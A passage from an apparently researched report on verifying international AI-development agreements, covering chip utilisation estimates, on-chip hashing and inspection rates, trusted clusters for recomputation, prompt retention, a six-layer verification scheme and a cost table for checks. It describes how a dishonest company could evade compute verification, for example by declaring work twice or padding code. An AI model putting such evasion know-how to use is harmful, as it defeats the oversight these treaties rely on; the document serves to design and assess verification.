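where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, were active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The company declares a training run of $10^{25}$ operations. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, the run explains 6.9 million chip-hours, or almost all of the time. If they could have achieved 50%, it explains only 5.6 million, and 1.6 million chip-hours are left over for other work.

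The result depends heavily on the verifier's estimate of utilisation, which Baker and colleagues note can range from below 1% to around 90%. They recommend a high estimate so that the prover can't pass off hidden work as inefficiency. An honest company with inefficient software would then look as if it were hiding something. A dishonest company could do work once and declare it several times, or pad its code with calculations it never ran.

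Measurements at the site, such as Kimpson's readings of supply current, can narrow this down. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The proposal explicitly excludes data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

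Shavit proposes detecting undeclared runs by recording evidence on the chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that explains every hash they found. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which is about 30 times smaller, would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

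Shavit estimates that 10 million chips worldwide would require 232,000 inspections a year, enough work for about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, so the worldwide total has probably passed 10 million since then. The number of inspections needed to catch a run of a given size rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips. Inspectors would also need a complete list of the chips, so Shavit proposes tracking each one from the factory.

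### Keeping models and data secret

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that repeating parts of a run can verify almost everything about it, because the operator hands over the entire transcript. That transcript contains the weights, data and methods, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to solve this. It has no outside connection, so the secrets can't leave, and the verifier learns only whether the checks passed. But each side needs to be sure the other hasn't tampered with the cluster, which is hard if one of them distrusts the country that designed or made the chips. The cluster also needs enough chips to repeat the work. Repeating 1% of a run that used 10,000 chips for three months would take 100 similar chips three months.

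For finished models, the prover has to keep users' prompts so that the verifier can rerun them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Privacy is the bigger problem, since prompts can contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep their data. The prover could delete prompts after a few days, let large customers keep their own records, or store only a sample of prompts, which the verifier picks from a list of their hashes.

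Shavit argues that companies would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase. Judging by the RepOps figures, requiring exact reruns could easily add more than 20%. This is a reason to prefer allowing small differences between runs, or methods that put the extra work on the verifier.

### Proposals that combine the checks

Baker and colleagues set out how different kinds of evidence could support one treaty. They argue that a verifier has to establish four things:

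- The prover did the declared work as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centres did no large undeclared jobs.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheater will target whichever of these is easiest to fake. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four points: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Recomputation mainly supports the sensor layer. Reruns confirm the declared work, and the sensors help check that this work accounts for everything the chips did.

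The scheme could also use timing. Baker and colleagues suggest making a workload depend on a value that the verifier supplies, which would prove that the results were produced after the verifier supplied it. They also suggest that network taps could send a cluster enough data to fill most of its memory and then request it back, much like the GPU memory test by Monfared and colleagues. Location checks could help with the search for hidden data centres by showing which registered chips have left their declared sites.

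The six layers depend on each other more than the description "largely independent" suggests. The network taps and the sensors both rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so a compromised cluster would weaken both. Nobody can repair a design flaw in the chip layer's hardware after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Based on published research and 18 expert interviews, they expect that provers could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses its staff for loyalty.

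### What each check costs

The published figures for the resources each check requires use different units, and some come from a single experiment. The location-timing figures are estimates from IAPS and a forum post, the self-checksum figures come from SAGE on an A100, and the memory-test figures come from an H100.

| Check | What it establishes | What it assumes | Load on the chip | Verifier's cost |
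|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location timing | A holder of the device key was within a certain distance | The key never left the chip, and the signal speed is right | One short signature, probably under 1 ms | Under $1 million for a worldwide network over several years, excluding firmware, the registry and investigators |
| Self-checksum | The GPU was running the expected code during the check | Exact hardware known, no outside help, a trusted program beside the GPU | About 0.5 s per check for the plain version | 22 to 102 s of processor time per check |
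| GPU puzzles | Much of the GPU's capacity was free | The GPU answered the puzzles itself | Constant use of processors and memory, with higher power use | Little computation, but up to 4.3 GB to receive per matrix answer |
| GPU memory test | A block of data was in the GPU's memory | The GPU answered itself, with no faster link than expected | 60 of 80 GB of memory, with little extra power use | A 60 GB copy of the data for each GPU, plus the hashing |
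| Recomputation of training | The declared data and settings lead to the declared model | No forged transcript, and a cluster both sides trust | Storage for checkpoints, plus 67–374% more training time with RepOps | About 1% of the original computation at a 1% sampling rate. No published figure for the trusted cluster |
| Recomputation of answers | The declared model gives these answers | Access to the weights, and a shared seed to check how the model chose its words | None with a shared seed, or 0.26 ms per token for TOPLOC | A fifth to a third of the original computation for each answer checked |
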